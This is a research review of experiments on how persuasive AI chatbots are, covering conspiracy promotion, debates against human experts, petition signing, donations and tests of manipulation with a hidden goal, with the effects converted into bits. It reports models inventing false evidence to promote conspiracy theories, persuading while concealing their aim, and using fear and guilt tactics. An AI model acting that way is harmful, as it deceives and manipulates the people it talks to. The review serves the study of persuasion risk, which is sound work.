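Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI can move people toward false beliefs as easily as away from them. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75, so that everyone's rating could rise or fall. A random half then talked to an AI that argued for the theory, and the rest talked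 to one that argued against it. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. The team left out a neutral chat because earlier experiments of this kind had found that neutral chats produced almost no change.

| Model | Rise in belief after arguing for (points) | Fall in belief after arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
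| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The prompts explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence in every row except the third. With that permission, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them, even though another AI fact-checked the theories in the first three experiments and classed 91% of them as false.

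When GPT-4o had no safeguards, the two arms ended 25.7 points apart. The published confidence intervals imply that second ratings had a standard deviation of about 21 points among people with the same starting belief and the same kind of chat. If those ratings follow a bell curve and half of the chats argue each way, the choice of side provides about 0.23 bits of information about the second rating. That is about nine times the Canadian figure of 0.026 bits, which also takes prior views into account. The screening probably explains part of the difference, since people who are unsure about a theory should be easier to move than voters during a campaign.

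Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it much worse at promoting the theories but hardly affected its debunking. The gap between the arms narrowed from 24.8 points to 15.5, and the information, calculated by the same method, fell from about 0.25 bits to 0.08. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't try. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When it did comply, it still had 64% of its usual effect. A chatbot can mislead with true statements by picking the suggestive ones and leaving out the context.

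### Why two-way experiments come closest, and what refusals change

Two-way experiments test persuasion in each direction on similar groups of people, so converting the results into bits requires no assumption about an untested argument. Both arms also do the same task, which makes it less likely that different kinds of people will drop out of each arm. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, about 6% of participants left after answering the opening questions, with no significant difference between the arms.

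The lack of a neutral chat matters little for measuring the capacity of text to steer human action, since the result of such a chat would most likely lie between the other two. The omission would matter to a campaign that wanted to know how much it gains by talking to voters at all.

A model's refusals can prevent the person prompting it from moving belief in one of two directions. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined in 15.6%. On average, belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The person writing the prompt can therefore ask the model to promote the theory or argue against it, but both instructions lower belief. The more similar their effects are, the less information the choice of instruction carries, even if every conversation changes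 the reader's mind.

This limit applies to the person writing the prompt. If the AI itself is the sender, refusing is one of its choices, and its capacity includes everything it could write. GPT-5.2's refusals don't show how well it would promote a conspiracy theory if it had other aims or if someone removed its safeguards. Removing safeguards made little difference to GPT-4o, but only because the standard version already complied 97% of the time.

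### Comparing models with each other and with campaign ads

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI chatbots with campaign ads in experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In August 2025, some participants chatted with an AI that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges. Others watched a 43-second video ad for the same policy, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. Compared with the placebo, the chats raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the ad by 13.5.

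On a second issue, the AI argued against a $15 federal minimum wage and raised opposition by 13.6 points. The matching ad failed to load, so the team estimated its effect at 5.9 points by reweighting data from an earlier study to resemble the new participants. This comparison is weaker because the team did not randomly assign people to the chat or the ad.

A typical chatbot wrote 614 words, while a 43-second video ad has time for perhaps 110. The experiment therefore shows that a chat persuades more than an ad, but not that the AI's arguments are more persuasive per word. Outcomes were missing for nearly 2% of the people assigned to a chatbot and 0.25% of the placebo group, a difference far too small to explain the effect.

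Differences between the models were modest. On tuition, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had an effect of 22.4 points, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 20.9, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 19.0 and xAI's Grok 4 18.8. In November 2025 the team tested newer models on both issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8.

Converting the tuition result into bits requires assuming a level of support in the placebo group. If it was 40%, the chats raised support to 60.3%, and an even mix of chat and placebo carries 0.030 bits. A baseline of 30% or 50% gives 0.031 bits. With the 40% baseline, the ad carries 0.013 bits. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 were 3.6 points apart, so switching between them would carry only about 0.001 bits.

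In the November experiment, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for the tuition policy by 31.4 points among people who had opposed it, but lowered it by only 7.1 points among those who had favored it. The argument for the policy may have been stronger, or opponents may have been easier to persuade than supporters. Either explanation fits the results, because prior views determined which argument people heard. For the same reason, each group has to be treated as a separate channel, whose two inputs are one argument and the placebo. If 10% of prior opponents in the placebo group supported the policy by the end, Claude's result among prior opponents corresponds to about 0.10 bits.

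### What an average can hide

A chat that raises average belief in a claim by two points might move everyone by two points, or it might move one person in 20 by 40 points and nobody else. If people's ratings also drift at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the drift hides most of a two-point shift, but a 40-point shift stands out. An observer who knows a person's first rating therefore learns 0.007 bits from the second rating about whether that person had this chat or a neutral one in the first case, and 0.020 bits, almost three times as much, in the second.

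Costello and colleagues found such a difference in practice. With GPT-4o's safeguards removed, arguments for and against a theory had similar average effects. But 16% of the people who heard the case against it moved at least 40 points toward the AI's position, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promoting a theory made many people slightly more open to it, while debunking led a smaller number to largely give it up. If nobody moved that far in the opposite direction, the large moves alone carry about 0.12 bits, half of the 0.23 estimated from the averages, though only about one in nine participants moved that far. Some people's ratings may be so unstable that they would have moved 40 points after any chat, which would make the true figure lower. The experiment had no neutral arm, so we can't tell how many such people there were.

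Individual changes could be large. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behavior, and 99% confident after a chat with standard GPT-4o. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

Some people were consistently easier to move than others. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and used machine learning to predict the gap between the two arguments' effects on participants' ratings. The gap was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter and 39.1 for the most movable. If ratings vary equally in both groups, the most movable quarter has almost four times as many bits. People who trusted AI moved further, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political views made no reliable difference.

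### Whether people say what researchers want to hear

After several minutes with a chatbot that praises one candidate, participants can guess what the researchers are looking for, and some may change their ratings to match. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because participants get the clue from the persuasive message itself. In an experiment where some participants talk to a chatbot that favors one candidate and others to a chatbot that favors the opponent, participants who comply would shift their ratings in opposite directions, widening the gap between the groups.

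Lin and colleagues told participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral. This may have hidden the aim at first, but probably not for three rounds of argument. The results are better evidence that participants were not just trying to please the researchers. The gap in candidate preference was more than three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the US, although the task was almost the same. In Canada, it shrank by more than half when the AI had to argue without facts. Participants could have seen which side the AI was on in all of these cases, so if they had only wanted to please the researchers, their answers would probably have shifted by similar amounts. However, Americans might have been less willing to go along with the AI to please the researchers, because most already had firm opinions about Trump and Harris.

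Costello and colleagues cite earlier research which found that this kind of compliance is not a serious problem in online experiments, and their fourth experiment adds evidence. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI had argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 argued for a theory, they raised belief by more than 20 points but willingness to post in its favor by only about 9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People who were trying to please the researchers should have given the expected answer to both questions.

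This is decent evidence, though a participant might move a slider to please a researcher and still not want to write something embarrassing. The posts were also hypothetical, because the team did not want to spread conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues had a similar ethical reason for relying on what people said. They told participants about the persuasion before election day to avoid affecting real votes, so they could not measure its effect on voting.

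Politeness is unlikely to explain most of these effects, but even a small contribution would matter when the effects are converted into bits. If politeness accounted for a fifth of the gap between two arms, removing it would reduce the number of bits by about 36%.

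## Experiments that limit how much text the AI can send

Chen, Kalla and Le's chatbots persuaded people more than a campaign ad did, but perhaps only because they used several times as many words. If influence grows with the amount of text, people's reading speed eventually limits that influence; otherwise, a short message could influence people nearly as much as a long conversation.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

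*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. In the first three of its four studies, participants in Britain rated one of ten policy positions before and after talking to a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control arm, an AI that chatted about something non-political. Participants were randomly assigned a partner and were not told whether it was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and six turns, each turn being one message from the participant and one reply. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and were instructed to persuade by providing information.

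The weakest human persuaders were 132 ordinary members of an online survey panel. Another 87 were the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions for everyone and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The 19 professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each group, except the ordinary panel members, could win up to £1,000.

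| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) | Effect in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 | 0.006 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 0.015 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 0.014 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 0.020 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 0.027 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report the effects only in points. The conversion to bits assumes that half of the chats are persuasive and half neutral, and that ratings after the same kind of chat have a standard deviation of 25 points. The AI's lead in the last row comes from Study 2 alone. Before coaching, the debaters were 6.0 points behind the AI in their own study.

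In the first two studies, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The chat software put the humans at some disadvantage. They couldn't type while waiting for the other person, and they couldn't paste in prepared answers. The paste restriction kept out text written by AI, but it also ruled out a method that campaigns use. The humans were also talking to strangers, so the results don't show that an AI would out-persuade a friend or a family doctor.

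### Holding the AI to human length and speed

In the first study, human debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies that averaged 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The second study tried to close the gap in persuasion by training the humans and slowing down the AI.

For the training, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. At any point in those conversations, they could see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward, they wrote 19% more words per message, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

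To slow down the AI, the software held back each reply for about as long as a debater would have taken to write it. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day to bring the running average toward the debaters' level. The limited AI averaged 55 words per reply, after a wait of 92 seconds.

The limit reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5). This eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, leaving an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

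More text therefore probably does mean more influence, but influence increases much less than text does. The unlimited AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and the limited one about 350, estimated by multiplying the average reply length by the average number of turns. The unlimited AI wrote more than five times as much text, but its effect was only about 1.4 times as large, 13.8 points instead of 9.6. With the same standard deviation of 25 points, this is about 0.055 bits instead of 0.027, or roughly double.

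Study 2 changed length and delay together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Someone who waits a minute and a half for three sentences may lose interest, and participants enjoyed talking to the limited AI less. But they kept talking to it for almost as many turns, 6.4 on average compared with 6.5 for the unlimited AI. A further experiment could separate the effects of length and delay by testing long, slow replies and short, immediate ones.

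The coached debaters also tied with the limited AI while writing less. Their conversations averaged only 4.7 turns, so they wrote about 280 words per conversation, a fifth less than the limited AI. Per word, they were probably at least as persuasive as the AI.

### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of facts it can fit into a conversation. Their software picked out each checkable claim, such as a statistic, and searched the web to verify it. The unlimited AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the limited AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims lowered the figure to 75%, which suggests false claims also helped persuade people.

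Participants' ratings of their partners fit this account. Limiting the AI's text lowered its ratings for argument strength and for how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

The evidence that the limit reduced persuasion is stronger than the evidence that fewer claims were the reason. The researchers randomly assigned the limit but not the number of claims, and the 13 groups differed in other ways. The coached debaters are a partial exception to the pattern. Coaching raised their count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The limited AI made more than twice that many claims and persuaded people no better. Something else, perhaps skill at answering objections, must have made up for the debaters' fewer claims.

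The team offers three reasons why more claims might persuade more, and its data can't separate them:

- Each claim might add a little to the case.
- A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader finds convincing.
- Readers might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

If readers respond to one argument that suits them, an AI that knew its reader well could leave out the others and be just as persuasive in a few sentences, so the limit on its text would hardly matter. If readers instead respond to the number of arguments, an AI could pad its case with weak claims, and it would make little difference which ones it chose.

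Earlier experiments provide some evidence that AI persuasion doesn't depend heavily on finding the right argument for each person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Giving the models information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, raised the persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average. But the models may have been poor at working out which argument would suit whom.

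In the same experiments, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasive effect. At that rate, losing 25 claims should have reduced the limited AI's effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2. The comparison is rough because the issues and models were different, but it suggests that the first dozen claims add more to the persuasive effect than the next two dozen. If missing claims explain all of the AI's loss in Study 2, each doubling of the number of claims added about 2.6 points.

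### One message instead of a conversation

Experiments can also limit an AI to a single message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues showed some participants a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 and had others talk with the same model. Conversations were more persuasive than messages by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that, for both models, messages moved people by about 7 points and conversations by a little over 10.

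The conversation was clearly more persuasive, but the message was far more efficient in its use of time. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives 238 words per minute as a typical speed for reading non-fiction. At that speed, a 200-word message takes 50 seconds to read, while conversations in these experiments lasted nine minutes on average. The message therefore produced about two-thirds of the effect in less than a tenth of the time. In bits, it conveyed a little under half as much as a conversation, because the number of bits grows with the square of the effect.

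A conversation also contains more text than a single message, so the result doesn't show that the back-and-forth itself persuades people. Testing that would require comparing the conversation with a single message as long as all the AI's replies put together.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested length and format separately with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Everyone described a theory and why they believed it, and the AI tried to talk most of them out of it. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants instead talked to an AI instructed to keep its replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive." This cut the AI's text from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and its factual claims from 26 to 18. Belief fell slightly more, by 13.8 points.

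After adjustment for initial belief, the shorter replies did better by 2.7 points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.5 to 6.9. (A credible interval is the range likely to contain the true value, given the data and the statistical model.) If each doubling of the number of claims added 2.6 points, as in Study 2, cutting claims from 26 to 18 would reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points, which is at the edge of that interval. So the experiment found no evidence that shorter replies persuade less, but it can't quite rule out a loss that large. It could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points in comparisons of this kind.

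What the AI cuts may also matter. When GPT-4 had to be brief, it kept most of its evidence and dropped much of the friendly talk. It still wrote 588 words per conversation, far more than the 350 that the limited AI wrote in Britain. Perhaps a limit reduces an AI's influence only when the AI has to cut evidence as well as padding.

Another version of the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and used stories and appeals to feeling instead. Belief fell by only 3.8 points, so the amount of text can't be all that matters. But the prompt removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so the experiment doesn't show which of these made the other versions more persuasive.

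The second experiment compared a full conversation about the participant's own theory with a single message about it. Relative to a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats versus dogs, the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Among people who initially leaned toward believing their theory, 23.1% leaned toward disbelief after the conversation, 16.8% after the message and 1.5% after the unrelated chat. If half of these people had the conversation and half had the unrelated chat, knowing which one a person had would provide 0.09 bits of information about whether that person came to lean toward disbelief. The figure would be 0.06 bits if the single message replaced the conversation.

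### How fast people can read and act

An AI can write faster than anyone can read, so reading speed limits how much text gets through. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in 28 to 45 bits per second when reading. Readers' eyes rest on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in seven to nine letters, or 28 to 45 letters per second. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit. At 238 words per minute and five letters per word, the same method gives about 20 bits per second, so their range applies to fairly fast readers.

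The unlimited AI in Britain probably wasn't far short of sending as much text as people had time to read. At 238 words per minute, its 1,900 words would take eight minutes to read, more than half of a typical 14-minute conversation. Someone who spent all 14 minutes reading would get through only about 3,300 words. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the text and each doubling of claims added 2.6 points, the extra words would increase the AI's effect by about two points. To gain much more, the AI would need better text or more of the reader's time.

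People act even more slowly than they read. Zheng and Meister put the information rate of human behavior at about 10 bits per second. One of their examples is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or ten letters per second. Another is a champion who memorizes a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion takes in 65 bits, or about 12 per second. Quick reactions to flashing lights run at about 5 bits per second and elite video gaming at about 10. Zheng and Meister consider many of these figures reliable to within a factor of two.

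The estimates count only differences that matter for the task. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder doesn't. The main dispute is over which differences to count. Xie and Alanwar describe a published reply by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate," but he called the argument for the limit "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. The objection hardly affects the comparison with persuasion experiments, because signing a petition or choosing a candidate is a deliberate act.

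Even for deliberate tasks, the figure depends on the method. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives a limit of 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the mental process that coordinates thought and action. Estimates for speech vary more. A study of 17 languages estimated 39 bits per second, but Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, got 13 for English conversation by using a language model to account for context. Context lowers the estimate because a rare word like "protein" is much less surprising in a sentence about eating fish than on its own.

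### Why so little of the text shows up in the answer

At 10 bits per second, a person's actions could convey about 8,400 bits during a 14-minute conversation, or about 2,500 at the lowest estimate of 3 bits per second. In Study 2, the unlimited AI's effect on participants' ratings was about 0.055 bits, or about 1/150,000 of the 8,400-bit figure.

Nearly all of this gap comes from the experiment's design. The experiment compares only two kinds of chat, persuasive and neutral, so the ratings can carry at most one bit. This limit accounts for a factor of 8,400. The remaining factor of about 18, from one bit to 0.055, reflects how people responded. They already had opinions, and their ratings varied so much that a 14-point shift was hard to see in any one person.

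The AI's 1,900 words contained about 9,500 bits of information, assuming five letters per word and one bit per letter. Most of those bits specify which facts the AI mentioned, in what order and in which words. Thousands of different conversations could have moved a participant's rating by the same amount, so the rating doesn't show which one took place. Participants may still have taken in much of this detail, and a different question would have revealed it.

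Suppose researchers gave people a text about an unfamiliar town and randomly chose one of two versions of each of 20 details, such as whether the market is on Tuesday or Friday. If readers later remembered each detail correctly 80% of the time, each answer would carry 0.28 bits, and all 20 would carry 5.6. That is about a hundred times as much as the policy ratings carried, even if the text changed no one's opinion about anything important.

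So the small number of bits in a persuasion study doesn't mean that readers ignored the text. A typist who copies a manuscript for 14 minutes turns about 8,400 bits of text into action, but only because the typist has agreed to type whatever is on the page. Participants in a persuasion experiment have made no such agreement, so the 8,400-bit figure doesn't mean that an AI could control that much of someone's behavior.

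## Experiments that measure signing and giving

Most persuasion experiments end with a rating on a scale, which requires no sacrifice from participants and has no effect outside the experiment. A few research teams have given people a chance to act after talking to an AI, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of their pay.

### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Its two studies, in September 2025 and March 2026, collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Software randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organization behind it, then chatted with an AI for about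 seven minutes. About four in five talked to an AI that had instructions to persuade them to sign and not to reveal that aim. The rest discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics.

After rating the petition again, participants said whether they wanted to sign it. Those who said yes could go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization and press the button to sign. The team counted people as signers only if they completed every step.

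In Study 1, the persuasive chat raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. Study 2 used newer models, new prompts and some different petitions, and the effect was 19.7 points. The new prompts don't explain all of the increase, because one prompt appeared in both studies and its effect also rose, from about 12 points to 16.

Study 1 measured three other actions:

- Participants could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4 to the organization. The persuasive chat raised donations by 8p on average, or 4.9% of the bonus.
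- They could click on the screen up to 100 times to earn 3p per click for the organization. The chat added 2.3 clicks, but the effect was not statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.
- They could leave the money they had raised with the organization or switch it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The chat raised the share who left it there by 11.3 percentage points.

About 4% of participants dropped out of Study 1 after being assigned a chat, which is too few to explain the effect on signing. Signers gave their contact details to a campaign group, so politeness toward the researchers is less likely to explain signatures than ratings, though any signatures added out of politeness would still count on the petition.

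### The petition effect in bits

Converting the effect into bits requires knowing what share of people sign after a neutral chat. The table shows the result for a range of possible baselines, assuming the sender uses persuasive and neutral chats equally often. The researchers did not make these conversions or the others in this section.

| Share signing after a neutral chat | Study 1 (+12.8 points) | Study 2 (+19.7 points) |
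|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.022 bits | 0.046 bits |
| 20% | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| 30% | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| 40% | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| 50% | 0.012 | 0.029 |

Even the lowest figure, 0.012 bits, is more than twice the information that the choice of chat gave about Canadians' stated votes. But persuading people to sign a petition is presumably easier than changing their vote. Even at the highest figure, a sender would need more than 20 readers to transmit one bit reliably.

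No AI tried to talk people out of signing, so these figures don't include any effect of arguing against it. If 10% of people sign after a neutral chat, such arguments could lower the rate by at most 10 percentage points.

### Eight ways to ask for a signature

Study 2 compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 participants:

- **Emotional activation** used vivid images and injustice to arouse empathy and outrage.
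- **Implementation intentions** had people plan when, where and how they would act.
- **Identity labeling** encouraged people to see themselves as someone who acts on their values.
- **Commitment escalation** led people from agreeing with shared values to making an explicit pledge.
- **Anticipated regret** asked people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.
- **Issue information** gave facts and expert findings about the cause.
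- **Impact information** gave evidence that one person's action makes a measurable difference.
- **The combined strategy** described all of the others to the AI and let it choose.

Every strategy raised signing. The combined strategy raised it most, by 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Issue information raised it least, by 16.2 points. Knowing whether someone got the best or the worst strategy would therefore provide only about 0.004 bits of information about whether they signed. Knowing whether they got the combined strategy or a neutral chat would provide 0.04 to 0.06 bits, depending on the baseline.

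Effects on attitudes varied much more. The strategies raised support for the petition by 0.02 to 0.25 SD, and some had no significant effect. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to getting people to act may be getting them into the conversation at all, rather than finding the right technique.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

The team found no sign that strategies that changed more minds also produced more signatures. Such a link would have let researchers use ratings to rank AI persuaders by their influence on action. In Study 1, which had 15 persuasive conditions (five models with three kinds of prompt each), the correlation between a condition's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in Study 2, it was 0.18.

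These correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few conditions. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.47 to 0.55 for Study 1 and −0.60 to 0.79 for Study 2. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, its true value would have to be about 0.67 in Study 1 and 0.85 in Study 2. Pooling the two studies gives an interval of −0.37 to 0.51, which is still consistent with a moderate correlation.

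Sampling error also makes it harder to detect a correlation between the strategies' effects on attitudes and their effects on signing. The published test for differences in signing between strategies gives a chi-square of 22.4, when chance alone would produce about 7, so nearly a third of the observed variation is probably sampling error. Even if the team had measured the effects on attitudes perfectly, a true correlation of 0.9 would show up as about 0.75 on average, barely above the 0.71 required for statistical significance with eight conditions. In Study 1, each condition had only about 430 people, so chance alone would typically move its signing rate by about two percentage points.

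The comparison between prompts is better evidence, because it uses thousands of people instead of a handful of conditions. In Study 1, issue information raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, and prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200 raised it by 0.07 SD. Their effects on signing were about 12 and 13 points, whereas issue information would have had almost three times the effect if signatures had risen in proportion to support. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference has a margin of error of roughly three points, which allows for a small advantage for information but rules out a threefold one. In Study 2, issue information again did well on attitudes, but its signing rate was about four points lower than that of the other strategies.

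Participants' reports of how much they learned fit this pattern. Conditions in which people felt they had learned more had larger effects on support, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies. For signing, the correlations were −0.15 and −0.16. The explanation for AI's advantage over human debaters is that it can fit more facts into a conversation. These results cast doubt on how far that explanation applies to action.

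Opinions are still relevant to signing. The correlations compare prompts rather than people, and people's attitudes mattered a great deal to who responded. The chats changed the attitudes of people who didn't already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who did. A supporter who already rates a petition seven out of seven can't move up the scale but may not have signed anything yet. The team concluded after checking that this limit on the scale could not explain the whole pattern. Political scientists make a similar distinction between persuading people and mobilizing those who already agree.

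Mobilization also makes the channel stronger for some readers than for others. Suppose half of all readers already support a petition, and a chat raises signing from 30% to 60% among them and from 10% to 20% among everyone else. The overall rate doubles from 20% to 40%, which corresponds to 0.035 bits, but the figure is 0.067 bits among supporters and only 0.014 among the others. An AI that wanted signatures would therefore do best to look for people who already agreed with it, even though an experiment that measured only attitudes would find little effect on them.

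### Raising money against professional canvassers

The fourth study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether the AI's advantage extends to donations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control arm, with an AI about something non-political. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude was told to explain what individual donations achieve.

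The AI raised donations by 21.3p per person compared with the control arm (95% confidence interval 16.6p to 26.0p), and the canvassers raised them by 6.6p (1.5p to 11.6p). As in the debating studies, the humans worked in a format that suits an AI, and canvassers might do better if they could see and hear potential donors.

The width of the confidence interval for the AI's effect implies that donations varied by about 40p among people with similar prior views. On that basis, the AI's effect is about 0.53 SD, or 0.05 bits per reader, and the canvassers' is about 0.005 bits. The AI's effect is therefore about three times the canvassers' in money and ten times in bits. The AI's figure is also uncertain, because only 341 people were in the control arm. The ends of its confidence interval convert to about 0.03 and 0.07 bits.

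An AI's influence on donations may depend heavily on whether it is trying to raise them. In the petition experiment, the chats raised donations by only 4.9% of the bonus, but the AI was asking for signatures. In the canvassing experiment, the AI asked for money for one well-known charity. The models and bonuses also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the small effect in the petition experiment doesn't establish a limit on how much an AI could raise donations if it tried.

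The donation results also show that recording only whether people gave, and not how much, would have lost most of the measured difference between the AI and the canvassers. Compared with the canvassers, the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points, and donors gave 12.9p more on average. The amounts people gave, including zeros, provide about 0.02 bits of information about whether someone talked to the AI or a canvasser. Whether they gave at all would provide about 0.003 to 0.005 bits for most plausible baseline donation rates.

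### Letters that didn't raise donations

Not every AI text gets people to act. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) assigned American parents to read about two possible climates in 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some read a factual report. Others read AI-generated letters written as if by a stranger living in 2050 or by their own child, with the child's name and other personal details included. Afterward, the parents could donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

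The letters increased parents' empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on donations or support for climate policy. The share who donated was 3 percentage points higher with the stranger's letters than with the report (interval −2 to 9), and 4 points higher with the child's letters (interval −2 to 10). These intervals rule out an effect as large as the one on signing petitions, but not a gap of 10 points, which would amount to 0.007 to 0.010 bits if between 20% and 50% of report readers donated.

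Because the comparison group also read about climate change, the experiment tested whether a personal story works better than plain facts. It can't show whether either text would raise donations compared with no text about the climate. As planned in advance, the team analyzed only the 1,654 people who read both scenarios. Of these, 659 had the report, 515 the stranger's letters and 480 the child's. If the three groups were equal in size beforehand, about 82% of those given the report read both scenarios, compared with 64% of those given the stranger's letters and 59% of those given the child's. The people who finished the letters may have differed from those who finished the report, so random assignment no longer fully ensures that the groups are comparable.

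### Petitions, investments and supplements

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments on a wider range of actions. The 10,101 participants, from Britain, the US and India, made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. A third of them talked to Gemini 3 Pro when it had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another third talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but no such instructions. The rest read information cards that favored one option.

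The published counts can be converted directly into bits. The table compares the cards with the AI that was instructed to manipulate. It assumes an even mix of the two and subtracts the average effect of sampling error.

| Action | After the cards | After the AI chat | Gap (points) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to sign a petition | 33.6% | 40.3% | 6.7 | 0.0032 |
| Donate to a campaign group | 12.1% | 14.7% | 2.6 | 0.0008 |
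| Ask to see a financial advisor | 17.0% | 19.7% | 2.7 | 0.0006 |
| Invest part of a bonus | 52.1% | 62.3% | 10.3 | 0.0074 |
| Ask to see a health advisor | 20.4% | 21.4% | 1.1 | 0 |
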